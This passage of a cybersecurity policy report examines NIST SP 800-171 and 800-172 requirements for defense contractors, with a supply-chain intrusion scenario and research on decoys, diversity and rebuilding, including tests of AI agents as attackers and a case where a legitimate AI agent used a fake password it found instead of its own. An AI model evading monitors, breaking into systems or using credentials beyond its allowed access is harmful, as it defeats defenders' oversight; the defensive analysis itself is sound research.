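Small firms have good reason to want to keep Revision 2 for now. Their security plans are written around it, and the department's scoring depends on it. A change would require new documents and, for many firms, a paid consultant. The department may also be about to redesign CMMC, and if it adopted Revision 3 now and altered the programme a year later, some firms would have to do the work twice. Universities also want more freedom to choose their own methods. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, the higher-education technology association, asked the task force for more flexible requirements, but universities might not find Revision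 3 more flexible once an agency had filled in all its blanks.

However, the department is enforcing a text that NIST has replaced, partly because users found it vague and partly because they skipped controls it assumed they already had. The delay also hurts companies entering the defense market today, which have to build their security to Revision 2 knowing that the department intends to replace it. It makes sense for them to build to Revision 3 with the department's published values and then check the result against Revision 2, but this takes more effort than following either revision alone.

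Judged on the text alone, the case for moving to Revision 3 is stronger, but how much the move would improve security depends on whether anyone checks compliance. In June 2026 a contractor called Logzone paid roughly $500,000 to settle allegations that it had given itself a nearly perfect score under Revision 2, which a Defense Department audit had found to be wildly inaccurate. The audit exposed the score, though more precise wording would have made it harder to defend. Independent assessors asked Davies how the department would now show that its contractors follow the rules, and she conceded that this was unresolved. The assessors lose business from the pause, but their question is still a good one. *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), by Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argues that this is not the moment to loosen the standard.

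Davies wants to replace occasional inspections with continuous checks that keep pace with attackers, citing the speed and scale of attacks now that frontier AI models exist. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said. Revision 3 would help a little, because its blanks let the department shorten a deadline for fixing software flaws without waiting for NIST to write a new edition. But the department would first have to adopt Revision 3 by changing both the contract clause and the CMMC rule. In *The DoD Said This Was Out of Scope* (2026), Summit 7 doubts that new rules could be finished before the 2028 election. If that is right, contractors will still be working to Revision 2 more than eight years after NIST published it.

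## What does SP 800-172 add against an intruder who gets in?

The baseline requirements in SP 800-171 are mostly meant to keep intruders out and limit what each account can reach. In both Revision 2 and Revision 3, they offer little beyond logs and some monitoring once a thief controls the engineer's account at the machine shop. Many of the enhanced requirements in SP 800-172 address what happens after an intruder gets in.

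### The adversary NIST has in mind

Ross and Pillitteri's September 2025 draft of the current edition defines an advanced persistent threat (APT) as an adversary or group with enough expertise and resources to "create opportunities" for itself. An ordinary criminal usually needs the machine shop to leave a weakness, such as an unpatched server. An APT can search for an undiscovered flaw or break into one of the shop's suppliers first.

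The draft also lists cyber, physical and deceptive ways for an APT to get in. The same group might attack the shop's network, bribe a cleaner to plug in a device, and pose as a customer. NIST's announcement of the 2021 edition mentioned only cyber and physical routes.

The group may aim to steal information, undermine the organisation's work, or gain a position from which it could do either later. A company that has lost no files may therefore still have an intruder waiting in its systems.

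The rest of the definition concerns persistence. The adversary keeps trying over a long period, avoids detection, adapts to the defences, and maintains as much contact with the target as it needs to carry out its plan. To maintain that contact, code planted on the shop's server has to receive orders and send files, and each exchange gives the shop a chance to notice it.

The definition does not mention states or set a minimum for money, staff or skill, so two agencies could have very different opponents in mind. The law firm Wiley, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, associates APTs with countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but a patient and well-funded criminal group would also fit the definition.

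NIST accepts that such an adversary may get past a company's defences "despite the best safeguards". The company then needs other measures to detect, confuse and obstruct the intruder. The draft sorts its 102 requirements under three strategies, with 28 of them under two.

### Penetration-resistant architecture

This strategy means designing a system so that an adversary has few chances to get in or stay. It covers 72 of the draft's requirements.

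Dual authorization (03.01.01E), or two-person control, requires two authorised people to approve certain actions, which the agency or the contractor chooses. At the machine shop, these might include creating an administrator's account and switching off a security tool. Neither an intruder with one administrator's password nor a dishonest administrator could then do these things alone. Separate requirements apply the same rule to moving or deleting logs, changing important parts of the system, wiping storage media and deleting backups.

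Ross and Pillitteri suggest in the draft that companies rotate the duty among staff to make collusion harder, and they warn that waiting for a second person could be dangerous in an emergency. The measure also fails if the intruder controls two administrators' accounts, or if the second person approves whatever the first one asks for. A small company with only one employee who understands its computers would have to hire somebody or pay an outside firm.

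Isolation of system components (03.13.04E) means putting a barrier, such as a firewall, between parts of a system that do different jobs. A related requirement (03.13.15E) gives the example of an airliner, where separate networks keep the in-flight entertainment away from the command-and-control functions. At the shop, the server with the drawings could sit behind a single monitored gateway. An intruder who lands on the receptionist's computer would then have to break in a second time. The baseline already asks for controls at important internal boundaries, but the enhanced requirement lets an agency name the components that the shop must isolate. (Isolation can also reduce the number of machines that the requirements cover, which is a separate benefit.)

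Device attestation (03.05.03E) checks the machine instead of the person using it. Before a laptop can connect, the network checks that its configuration is approved, for instance by comparing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the laptop's software, with a recorded value. If an intruder has altered the software, the hash no longer matches and the network can refuse the connection. Legitimate updates also change the hash, so the organization has to control updates and record the new value each time. The check does not stop an intruder who works through an engineer's unaltered laptop.

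### Damage-limiting operations

These are the procedures a company uses to detect successful break-ins and limit their effects, including the effects of break-ins it never detects. The label appears on 44 requirements in the draft.

A security operations centre (03.06.01E) is a team that watches the company's systems and responds to incidents. It combines data from firewalls, routers and individual computers, so its analysts can connect events that look harmless separately. For example, a failed login on one machine and a large file transfer from another might seem harmless until an analyst sees that both involved the same account. Small companies can pay an outside firm to do this.

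Threat hunting (03.11.02E) means searching for intruders whom the existing safeguards have missed. Hunters assume that somebody may already be inside and look for traces, such as unusual network traffic or files that have changed for no clear reason. Monitoring tools typically raise an alert only when something matches a rule, so hunting is useful against an adversary who has studied the usual tools and knows how to avoid setting them off.

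Behaviour analysis (03.06.03E) means studying suspicious activity to learn how the adversary works. If an account suddenly starts searching for one drawing, the search terms show what the intruder wants. A company that maintains a fake environment for intruders can watch them there at less risk and use what it learns to protect the real one.

The draft also puts tainting (03.14.16E) under this strategy. Tainting means planting something in the data that will reveal a theft. The simplest version is a false email address in a customer database. If a message arrives at that address, somebody has probably copied the database. A more active version is software hidden in a file that contacts the company when a thief opens the file and may reveal where it has gone. The shop could use tainting to detect the theft of a drawing, but not to recover it.

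### Cyber resiliency

Cyber resiliency is the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks, so that the organisation can keep working while an adversary is active. Only 14 of the draft's requirements have this label, and 12 of those also belong to one of the other strategies.

Non-persistent components (03.14.15E) are parts of a system that the company regularly shuts down and restarts from a known clean state. If the shop rebuilds a server every night, an intruder who planted a tool on it during the day has to plant it again. The shop doesn't have to know that anyone has broken in, which is a large advantage against an adversary who hides well. A companion requirement, refresh from trusted sources (03.14.04E), covers the source of the clean copy, and NIST's examples are read-only media and secure offline storage. The draft lists it under penetration resistance, although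 it makes most sense as part of the same routine.

Decoys (03.13.08E) are components meant only to attract attacks. The shop could set up a server that appears to hold missile drawings. No employee has a reason to open it, so almost any visit deserves attention. The shop has to separate the decoy from its real systems, or malicious code could spread between them.

Recovery and reconstitution (03.08.04E) means returning the system to a known state within a set time after a compromise. The company first restores its essential work, then returns everything to full operation and checks it. This is valuable against sabotage, which aims to stop the shop from making brackets, but much less useful against theft.

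The draft has surprisingly few resiliency requirements, given its premise that the adversary will get in. The shortage is smaller than the labels suggest, because several measures listed under penetration resistance, including isolation and dual authorization, are most useful against somebody who is already inside. The draft contains no evidence on whether deception and non-persistence work in practice.

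### The effects on the intruder

Ross and Pillitteri also label each requirement in the draft with its intended effects on the adversary. There are five, which they take from NIST's guidance on resilient systems:

| Effect | Meaning | An example from the draft | Requirements with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Deter the adversary, divert it to another target or feed it false information | A company plants false plans for its future defences, and the adversary builds malware to defeat protections that don't exist | 2 |
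| Preclude | Prevent an attack from having an impact | A company disables a network connection that it doesn't need | 83 |
| Impede | Make an attack slower, more expensive or narrower | A company adds a mass of valid but useless data, so the thief has to copy and sort through more | 66 |
| Limit | Reduce how long the damage lasts or how far it spreads | A company restores corrupted files from older, clean ones | 21 |
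| Expose | Detect the adversary, study it and warn others | A company moves its sensors around and plants tainted data to catch files on their way out | 38 |

Most requirements have more than one label, so the numbers add up to more than 102. SP 800-172 divides each effect into narrower ones, 15 in all. Device attestation, for example, has the labels "Preclude (Preempt), Impede (Exert), Expose (Detect)". It should prevent an altered device from connecting, force the intruder to spend more effort, and reveal the alteration. Threat hunting should remove the intruder's tools, shorten the intrusion, reduce the damage, and detect and examine the intruder's methods.

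The labels are judgements, and some are odd. NIST describes decoys in its commentary as a way to deflect attacks from real systems, but labels them only as exposing the adversary and limiting the damage. Only randomness and concealment are labelled as redirecting the adversary. NIST also applies the label "preclude" to staff training and signed access agreements, though neither could reliably prevent an attack from having an impact.

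NIST anticipates part of this objection. It warns that no effect "can be assumed to be complete", even where a name such as "negate", "detect" or "expunge" suggests otherwise. A defender can make an attack less likely or less harmful but cannot remove the risk. Each effect also concerns only one event in an attack, such as an attempt to copy a file. An adversary who fails may well try another way the next day, although NIST thinks that repeated failures could have a wider effect.

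### From 35 requirements to 103

Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-172 Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* counts 35 requirements in the 2021 edition, from which the Defense Department still draws its CMMC Level 3 requirements. Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* reports that the May 2026 edition added 80 requirements, withdrew 12 and significantly changed another 12. These figures imply that the May 2026 edition has 103 requirements, more than three-quarters of them new.

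Some companies will see a higher total of 115, which appears in the *NIST SP 800-172 Compliance Resource Center* from ComplianceForge, a company that sells compliance documents. This is 80 plus 35 with nothing subtracted, so it probably includes the withdrawn requirements, whose numbers NIST leaves in the list as placeholders. The 2025 draft has 114 numbers and 102 live requirements, which suggests that NIST added one requirement between the draft and the final text. The draft's general structure seems to have survived, since *NIST SP 800-172 Revision 3 Final* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Petronella Tech, describes the same 17 families and strategies, and the same number for decoys.

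NIST says that the new material covers access control, the division of networks into segments, the tracking of equipment and software, and the supply chain. Three families are new, matching those that Revision 3 added to the baseline. In the draft, the supply chain family has five requirements:

- agreements under which suppliers report compromises
- inspection of equipment for tampering
- measures against counterfeit parts
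- records of where each component came from and who has changed it
- checks on what a product contains

The new planning family adds a requirement to buy certain safeguards from different suppliers, so that one product may catch what another misses.

NIST withdrew the 12 old requirements because they were no longer relevant or other requirements covered them. The draft attributes the additions to recent threat intelligence, data from real attacks, and the document's broader aims, which now include integrity and availability. It does not connect each requirement to particular attacks, so a reader cannot check whether the data support it.

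Petronella Tech calls the expansion beyond confidentiality the biggest substantive change. This is somewhat overstated, since NIST's 2021 announcement already named integrity and availability. The draft differs more in its requirements, which include protection against attacks that overload a system, regular tests of backups, and checks on the data that a program accepts. The draft isn't entirely consistent, because a footnote still places harm to the integrity and availability of CUI itself outside the document's explicit purpose.

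Some of the added requirements have little to do with exceptional adversaries. The draft marks 17 as controls that are in the moderate set for federal systems but that NIST had left out of SP 800-171. They include automatic alerts and checks for altered software, which would have helped the machine shop against ordinary criminals. A federal agency would normally apply these controls to any system it rated moderate, but a contractor must apply them only if an agency selects them from the enhanced list. The draft does not restore spam filtering, although it includes a requirement (03.13.14E) to open suspicious attachments and links in an isolated environment first.

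### A state group in a supplier's update

Suppose an agency has called the missile program critical and written every enhanced requirement into the machine shop's contract, though agencies are unlikely to require them all. To get the drawings, a foreign intelligence service breaks into the small company that makes the shop's inventory software and hides its own code in the next update. The software company signs the update and sends it to all its customers.

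The baseline requires the shop to correct software flaws promptly, and the update corrects several, so the shop has a reason to install it quickly. The enhanced requirements offer some chances to stop the update at this point, but most are weak. The supplier has agreed to report any compromise (03.17.01E) but doesn't know that it has one. The shop's records of origin (03.17.04E) correctly show that the update came from the supplier, so they don't reveal the inserted code. A check of the product's contents (03.17.05E) might reveal a component that shouldn't be there, unless the group inserted its code before the supplier listed the components.

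The shop also has to test the update before finishing the installation (03.04.07E) and check the software's integrity, for example at startup (03.14.08E). The update passes both checks because its signature is genuine and the group has written its code to do nothing for two weeks. Two administrators review the test results and approve the change.

When the code activates, it contacts its operators through the connection that the inventory program normally uses for updates. If isolation (03.13.04E) limits the program to a few machines, the group still has to find a way to the drawings. But inventory software has to reach most of a company's computers to count them, so the shop may have opened its internal firewalls to this program. An intelligence service would therefore have good reason to choose a supplier of inventory software.

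The shop rebuilds its inventory server every night (03.14.15E), which deletes any extra tools the group installed during the day. But the shop has added the update to the clean copy it rebuilds from, so each rebuild reinstalls the hidden code.

The group then steals an administrator's password and begins to look around. The enhanced requirements are more useful here:

- The shop monitors accounts for unusual use (03.01.08E), and may notice an administrator who logs in at three in the morning.
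- Dual authorization (03.01.01E) prevents the group from creating a new administrator's account with one stolen password.
- The logs sit on a separate machine (03.03.01E), so the group cannot erase its traces by taking over the server where it left them.
- A decoy server (03.13.08E) appears in the group's search results next to the real one.

A skilled group can avoid some of this by working in office hours and copying what the real administrator does, but it would have to move slowly and learn which servers the staff use before opening any of them. It would have less to worry about under the baseline, where a weekly review of the logs could arguably be enough to comply.

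Over the following months, the shop's threat hunters (03.11.02E) look for traces of an intruder. They may find nothing, because they are a small team trying to detect an intelligence service. Their best chance may be that one of the hundreds of other companies that received the same update discovers the code first. The shop has to take part in sharing threat information (03.11.01E) and collect indicators of compromise, the technical traces of known intrusions (03.11.09E). Once another victim publishes the address that the code contacts, the shop can search its own records for it in an afternoon. The baseline also requires contractors to watch for attacks, but it does not require this kind of exchange.

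If the group reaches the drawings before then, the shop may get an alert that CUI is travelling outside its usual paths (03.14.17E). A tainted drawing (03.14.16E) may also send a signal when somebody opens it. But the signal comes after the theft, and a careful thief will block it by opening the drawing on a computer with no internet connection.

After the discovery, a response team has to be ready within a set time, with people who can analyse malicious code and preserve evidence (03.06.02E). The shop then restores its systems to a known state (03.08.04E). Last week's version would still contain the intruder's code, so the shop needs to have kept configurations from before the update, several months earlier (03.04.06E).

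In this story, the enhanced requirements do little to prevent the break-in. They help more afterwards, because the group is more likely to make a visible mistake and the shop is better able to remove the intruders. The shop can keep its drawings from being stolen only if the group is slow to find them. If the group finds them within a week, nearly everything the shop does in the following months will only help it work out what was stolen.

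### What NIST leaves to agencies and contractors

The machine shop in the example had every requirement, but agencies choose which SP 800-172 requirements to apply. The draft advises them to balance their choices across the three strategies and to aim for a broad range of effects. An agency that chose only from penetration-resistant architecture, the largest group, would give the shop very little help in the months after the break-in. Some requirements also depend on others. For example, the requirement for randomness depends on the one for concealment and misdirection.

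As in Revision 3 of the baseline, many requirements have blanks for the agency or the contractor to fill in. The draft lists more than 120 blanks, and several would have decided the outcome in the example: how often the shop hunts for threats, what counts as unusual use of an account, how quickly the response team must arrive, and how many old configurations the shop keeps. If the agency let the shop decide how often to hunt, the shop could hunt once a year and still comply, and the group could have entered and left between two hunts.

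Other requirements have no blank where a reader might expect one. The draft requires a contractor to maintain a security operations centre but doesn't specify its hours, and it requires decoys without specifying how many or how convincing they must be. NIST's commentary describes what a good centre does, but it isn't binding. NIST also leaves guidance on implementation to the agencies, which can include it in their contracts.

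The draft of SP 800-172 also does not list the threats or attacks that would call for the enhanced requirements. NIST may have good reasons for this, since a published list would go out of date and adversaries could read it too. But an agency worried about malicious updates has to work out for itself which requirements would help, and the labels do not show how many would be enough. A contractor that has met every requirement in its contract can show what it has installed, but that alone does not establish which adversaries it could withstand. Penetration testing (03.12.01E), in which hired specialists try to break in, comes closest to establishing this, but the draft leaves blank how often the contractor must do it and which systems it must test.

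## Do deception, diversity and non-persistence work?

The least conventional techniques in SP 800-172 are deceiving attackers, deliberately mixing technologies, and regularly rebuilding machines. The Defense Department left all three out of CMMC Level 3. Ross and Pillitteri cite no trials of them in the 2025 draft, but other researchers have tested decoys on professional hackers and, more recently, on AI agents. The evidence on diversity comes mostly from studies of accidental faults and published flaws. The argument for rebuilding is based largely on arithmetic.

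### Decoys against human attackers

An intruder who has just entered a network has to learn about it from how its machines respond, so a defender who controls some of those responses can detect the intruder and waste their time. Besides decoys and tainted data, the draft has requirements for concealment and misdirection (03.13.03E), such as disguising one kind of system as another, and for randomness (03.13.02E), such as doing routine tasks at different times of day. Of these measures, decoys have the best evidence that they work.

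*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a pilot study in which a team of three red-teamers, specialists whom organisations hire to attack their own networks, attacked a live research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, nobody told them about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines on the part of the network they attacked but drew 83% of their exploits (attempts to use a flaw to break in). When the exploits failed, the red-teamers blamed their typing or tools and didn't suspect the machines.

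An experiment with three people and no control group proves little, so the researchers ran a much larger one, whose design is described in *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues). *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 professional red-teamers. Each spent a day attacking an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. About half also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans much like real machines but which nobody could break into. The researchers warned some participants in each group that the network might contain deception.

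| Group | Participants | Successful exploits reported (average) | Alerts for attacks on real machines with EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

The pooled averages in the same paper are 6.5 successful exploits without decoys and 1.4 with them. These averages don't quite match the group figures, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

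The most important result for a defender is that every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a break-in to a real machine. If somebody at the machine shop had been watching for such alerts, they would have had a chance to respond in time.

The evidence on theft is weaker. The researchers found signs that 13 participants without decoys had copied valuable files, compared with 6 who faced decoys. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), although the paper's discussion calls it significant.

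Participants who had both decoys and a warning went looking for the deception and touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those with decoys but no warning. However, only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 in the unwarned group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as slower progress, but the warning may also have helped some people avoid the decoys. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes: "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot" (a decoy system). A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect.

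One objection is that the decoys doubled the number of targets, which would slow any attacker down even if the extra machines were real. Ferguson-Walter agrees, but replies that adding targets is part of how decoys work. That seems fair, since a defender doesn't need to know why an attacker is slow.

The artificial setting is a bigger problem. More than half of the participants said their usual jobs last a week or more, and an APT may have months. There were no live defenders and no penalty for being noticed, so participants may have been less careful than a spy. The researchers also compared the groups on many measures and left out non-significant comparisons for lack of space, which makes it more likely that some of the published differences arose by chance. A separate controlled experiment, the Moonraker study, makes that risk less worrying. Ferguson-Walter reports that fewer participants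 who faced deception completed their task, and that those who did took longer.

Before the fourth attack in the pilot study, the researchers gave the red team the decoy product's user guide and marketing material. The red-teamers still found decoys harder to identify than they expected, but they now knew what triggered an alert and could avoid detection, though only by using older and slower methods. A contractor could therefore disclose that it uses decoys, and perhaps benefit from doing so, but it should keep the product and its settings secret.

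Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has tried deception products in ordinary organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* describes a pilot project with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. The NCSC found that outcomes are hard to measure, and that without good data and context a product may generate noise instead of insight. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports positive results and a warning that decoys could create a false sense of security. The trials suggest that ordinary organisations can use these products, but don't show how many thefts the products would prevent.

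### Decoys against AI agents

Some of the effect in these studies came from human weaknesses such as self-doubt and frustration, which an AI agent may not share. The results of experiments in 2026 seem to conflict, but much of this comes from differences in where the researchers put the decoys and what the defender already knew.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, set AI agents to steal records from a small test system that leaked a genuine password. In the first trials, an agent ignored every decoy beside the leak, took the real password and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the system, with 20 sessions each:

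| Version | Records stolen | Attacker detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced with a fake password | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from closing the leak, and the fake password added only detection. The models were small, and the system had one weakness that the defender already knew about. Still, the experiment is a useful corrective to studies that compare a network full of decoys with an unprotected one.

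Defenders often don't know where their weaknesses are. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense for this case. An AI model reads a web application's source code, without any information about the application's known flaws, and plans fake pages and passwords for it. Once a visitor does something revealing, such as using a fake password, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application that holds no real secrets.

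On 40 applications with critical flaws, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack tool that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, broke into 20 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of its runs against the defence were valid. Roh and colleagues had developed the defence on these applications, so they also tried ARTEX on 20 new ones, where it broke into 15 without the defence and none with it. In about half of its runs against the defence, ARTEX's exploit worked on the isolated copy, where the defence had diverted the attack without having to find or fix the flaw.

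This is the best evidence that deception can prevent a theft, but it has important limits. Each attacker in the experiment kept a single identity, whereas a real one could change its address and start again as a new visitor. Any request that arrives before the router has recognised the attacker still reaches the real application. The result depends on both the router and the decoys, so a contractor who set up only a fake server couldn't expect the same protection.

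Decoys that change during an attack may work better than fixed ones. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that fixed decoys and similar tricks influenced fewer than a fifth of the steps that six AI models took. Their system invents new fake files and records as the agent explores. About half of the agents' actions went to these decoys, and no agent broke into the real target in three attempts at each of 60 model-application pairings.

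The main objection is that AI attackers can learn to recognise decoys. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, found that agents told how to recognise honeypots identified 97% of them, compared with 19% for agents without that advice. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out that developers increasingly train their models to resist hidden instructions, which can weaken decoys that contain them.

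This is consistent with the Tularosa result, because the warned red-teamers knew only that there might be deception and wasted time looking for it, while the agents knew what to look for. Cordeiro and colleagues used widely available open-source honeypots, whose telltale signs other researchers had already published. A defender could build unusual decoys instead, but this takes work, and an attacker with enough resources could study those too.

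AI also weakens the assumption that only intruders touch decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent that already had the correct password found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. A company whose own AI agents search its files can expect some false alarms. Ghifiardi suggests responses that are easy to reverse, such as a 15-minute block.

### Diversity

If every computer at the machine shop runs the same operating system, an exploit that works on one will probably work on the rest. Under the heterogeneity requirement (03.13.01E), a contractor must use different technologies for whichever components the agency or the contractor names. The supplier diversity requirement (03.15.03E) applies the same idea to security products, such as antivirus software.

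Diversity might have helped the shop against the malicious update described earlier. With two inventory programs from unrelated suppliers, each on half of its computers, the foreign intelligence service's code would have reached only half of them. (This would be little comfort if the drawings were in that half.)

The benefit of diversity depends on whether different products fail independently. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of getting through each of two barriers. The chance of getting through both is 1% if the barriers' weaknesses are unrelated, but still 10% if they share all their weaknesses.

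John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem. The researchers ran the programs on a million random test cases. Individually, the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, because the programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. That was about ten times as many cases as expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent.

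Diversity can still help, since most failures in the experiment affected only a few of the programs. But multiplying the products' failure probabilities as if they had nothing in common overstates the benefit. Attackers may reduce the benefit further, because they can look for a flaw that two products share, while random tests find one only by luck.

More recent work on security flaws is a little more encouraging. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (2014), Miguel Garcia, Alysson Bessani and colleagues examined 18 years of published vulnerabilities in 11 operating systems. Several combinations of systems shared few vulnerabilities, so choosing platforms carefully could avoid most shared flaws. This evidence is indirect, since published lists leave out the secret flaws that an intelligence service might use. Two different operating systems may also run the same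 browser or file-sharing program, and one flaw in that program could let an attacker into both.

For confidentiality, how the different products are arranged matters as much as how many there are. Diversity adds work for an intruder who has to get through one supplier's firewall and then another supplier's server. If the shop instead keeps copies of the same drawing on a Windows server and a Linux server, the intruder can attack whichever is easier. Keeping copies on both helps the shop stay running during an attack, but it makes the drawing easier to steal.

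Diversity also takes a lot of work to maintain. A second platform needs its own updates and secure settings, and staff who understand both platforms. Ross and Pillitteri warn that the added complexity could lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. An organisation with one part-time administrator may well be less secure with two operating systems that she updates late than with one that she updates promptly.

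Some forms of diversity need much less work from staff. For example, modern operating systems can load parts of a program at random places in memory, so an exploit that relies on a fixed location may fail on the next machine. The draft lists this technique under memory protection (03.14.14E). An attacker who can first find out where the parts are can get around it.

The draft also includes moving target defence (03.13.05E), which changes where a system stores or processes data, at fixed or random intervals. Intruders then have to find the data again, and may reveal themselves while searching. But the engineer's software also has to find the drawing after each move, so a directory on the network must record its location. An intruder who controls her account can probably use the same directory. Moving target defence should therefore work better against someone scanning the network from outside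 than against someone who has taken over a legitimate account.

### Non-persistence

Regularly rebuilding systems from a clean copy (03.14.15E) should delete any implant, which is code an intruder leaves behind to keep access. The benefit depends on how often the company rebuilds and how quickly the intruder works.

Suppose the shop rebuilds a server every *T* days, and an intruder needs *t* days on it to reach and copy the drawings. Suppose also that each rebuild removes the intruder completely, and that the intruder arrives at a random moment between two rebuilds. If *t* is at least as long as *T*, the intruder never finishes. If it is shorter, the chance of finishing before the next rebuild is 1 − *t*/*T*:

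| Time the intruder needs (*t*) | Nightly rebuild | Weekly rebuild | Monthly rebuild (30 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 75% | 96% | 99% |
| 2 days | 0% | 71% | 93% |
| 10 days | 0% | 0% | 67% |

Rebuilding therefore helps a lot against slow intruders and very little against fast ones. Keeping the schedule secret also helps, because an intruder who knows it can break in just after a rebuild and have the whole interval to work in, which is enough time whenever *t* is shorter than *T*.

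The zeros are too optimistic because they depend on the intruder starting from scratch after every rebuild. A rebuild deletes the intruder's tools, but the intruder still knows the layout of the network and keeps any files already copied. Suppose work carries over between rebuilds and breaking in again takes *r* days. The intruder then gets *T* − *r* days of useful work per interval and needs *t*/(*T* − *r*) break-ins, rounded up.

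If the job takes 10 days and each break-in takes six hours, the intruder must break in 14 times with nightly rebuilds, twice with weekly rebuilds and once with none. If the shop has a 10% chance of noticing each break-in, the intruder goes unnoticed about 23% of the time with nightly rebuilds, 81% with weekly rebuilds and 90% with none. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why rebuilding works best with good monitoring. If the shop never looks for intruders, rebuilding only delays them.

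The value of *t* may be falling. Roh and colleagues say that real attackers using ARTEX sometimes gained privileged access within hours of first targeting a victim, which would make even a nightly rebuild too slow in many cases. However, Ross and Pillitteri caution against rebuilding so often that the system becomes unstable.

The model also assumes that a rebuild removes everything, which can fail in several ways:

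- The clean copy may not be clean, as happened with the malicious update in the earlier example.
- The implant may be in the firmware, the built-in software that starts the computer before the operating system loads. The security company ESET reported in 2018 that one such implant, LoJax, survived both a new operating system and a new hard disk. A separate requirement (03.14.10E) covers the protection of this software.
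- The intruder may have a stolen password. Rebuilding the server doesn't change the engineer's password, so the intruder can simply log in again, and *r* falls to almost nothing.
- The original flaw may still be there, since the clean copy has the same software as before.
- The intruder may have spread. If the shop rebuilds its servers on different nights, code on one can reinfect another the next morning.

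A company could deal with most of these problems by updating the clean copy, keeping it offline, replacing passwords and keys at each rebuild, and rebuilding connected machines together. A contractor could still claim to meet the requirement by restarting one server every night from an old copy, but that would do little to stop an intruder with a stolen password.

### Which techniques suit model weights

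Deception has the best evidence of the three. The evidence is strong that it detects intruders, reasonably good that it slows them down, and still tentative that it prevents theft. No experiment described here tested it against a real intelligence service over several months.

Deception is also well suited to protecting model weights. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at various stages of training, and they can easily make a fake one by giving a file of random numbers a plausible name and size. They can then set an alarm for anyone who opens it. An old, weak model would be more convincing, since a thief who runs the random numbers will quickly notice that they are useless, but the alarm will already have gone off by then.

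An intruder who reads the company's training scripts will see where the real checkpoints are and may ignore a decoy checkpoint in another folder, as Ghifiardi's agent did. A fake password for the storage system, left where an intruder would look for the real one, is probably a better trap.

Tainting is less promising. A file that contains only numbers cannot contact its owner. A developer could instead train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret phrase, and then try the phrase on suspicious public services. This might expose a company that sells access to a stolen model, but not a government that uses one in private.

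There is good evidence that different products share more faults than one would expect, but only indirect evidence on how much diversity hinders intruders. An AI developer has little reason to run the same weights on several platforms for security, since each platform gives a thief another way in. It makes more sense to use different suppliers for successive barriers, such as the gateway around the weights and the system that monitors it.

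The mechanism behind non-persistence is convincing, but its evidence is the weakest of the three, because none of the experiments above measured how rebuilding affects real intruders. It also suits some of a company's systems better than others. Servers that answer users' questions do little long-running work, so a developer can rebuild them often. A large training run may occupy thousands of machines for weeks, and interrupting it loses all the work since the last checkpoint. The developer could rebuild a few machines at a time during planned pauses, but the rebuilt machines would then rejoin others that may still carry the intruder's implant.

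Weights are large files, so copying them can add a lot to *t*. If a developer limited outgoing traffic to one gigabyte an hour, a one-terabyte model would take about six weeks to copy. Each time the developer rebuilt the server, the thief would have to break in again, past any decoys and alarms, though they would keep what they had already copied.

Deleting information that is no longer needed is simpler than any of the measures above and may be more useful. The draft requires contractors to do this (03.14.05E, on non-persistent information), and a developer that deletes old checkpoints leaves fewer for an attacker to steal.

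## Why do the enhanced requirements apply to so few programs?

Very few contractors have to meet the enhanced requirements, because an agency must first ask for them in a contract. When NIST published the first draft in 2019, the Defense Department expected to ask only a few dozen companies to meet them. Contractors and universities doubted that the number would stay so small. The department later chose a shorter list of requirements but expected to apply it to many more companies.

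### The 2019 draft and its price

In 2011 the department proposed separate contract clauses for "basic" and "enhanced" safeguarding of unclassified information, but it eventually abandoned the idea, as The Government Contractor's *Guerrillas Of The NIST* (2019) recounts. The enhanced tier returned in June 2019 as a NIST draft, SP 800-171B. According to NIST's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), the department had asked for more guidance after a "barrage of serious cyberattacks" on critical programs and high value assets.

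The draft had 33 requirements in 10 of the 14 families. It added nothing on logging, maintenance, storage media or physical protection. Like today's edition, it applied only through a contract or other agreement.

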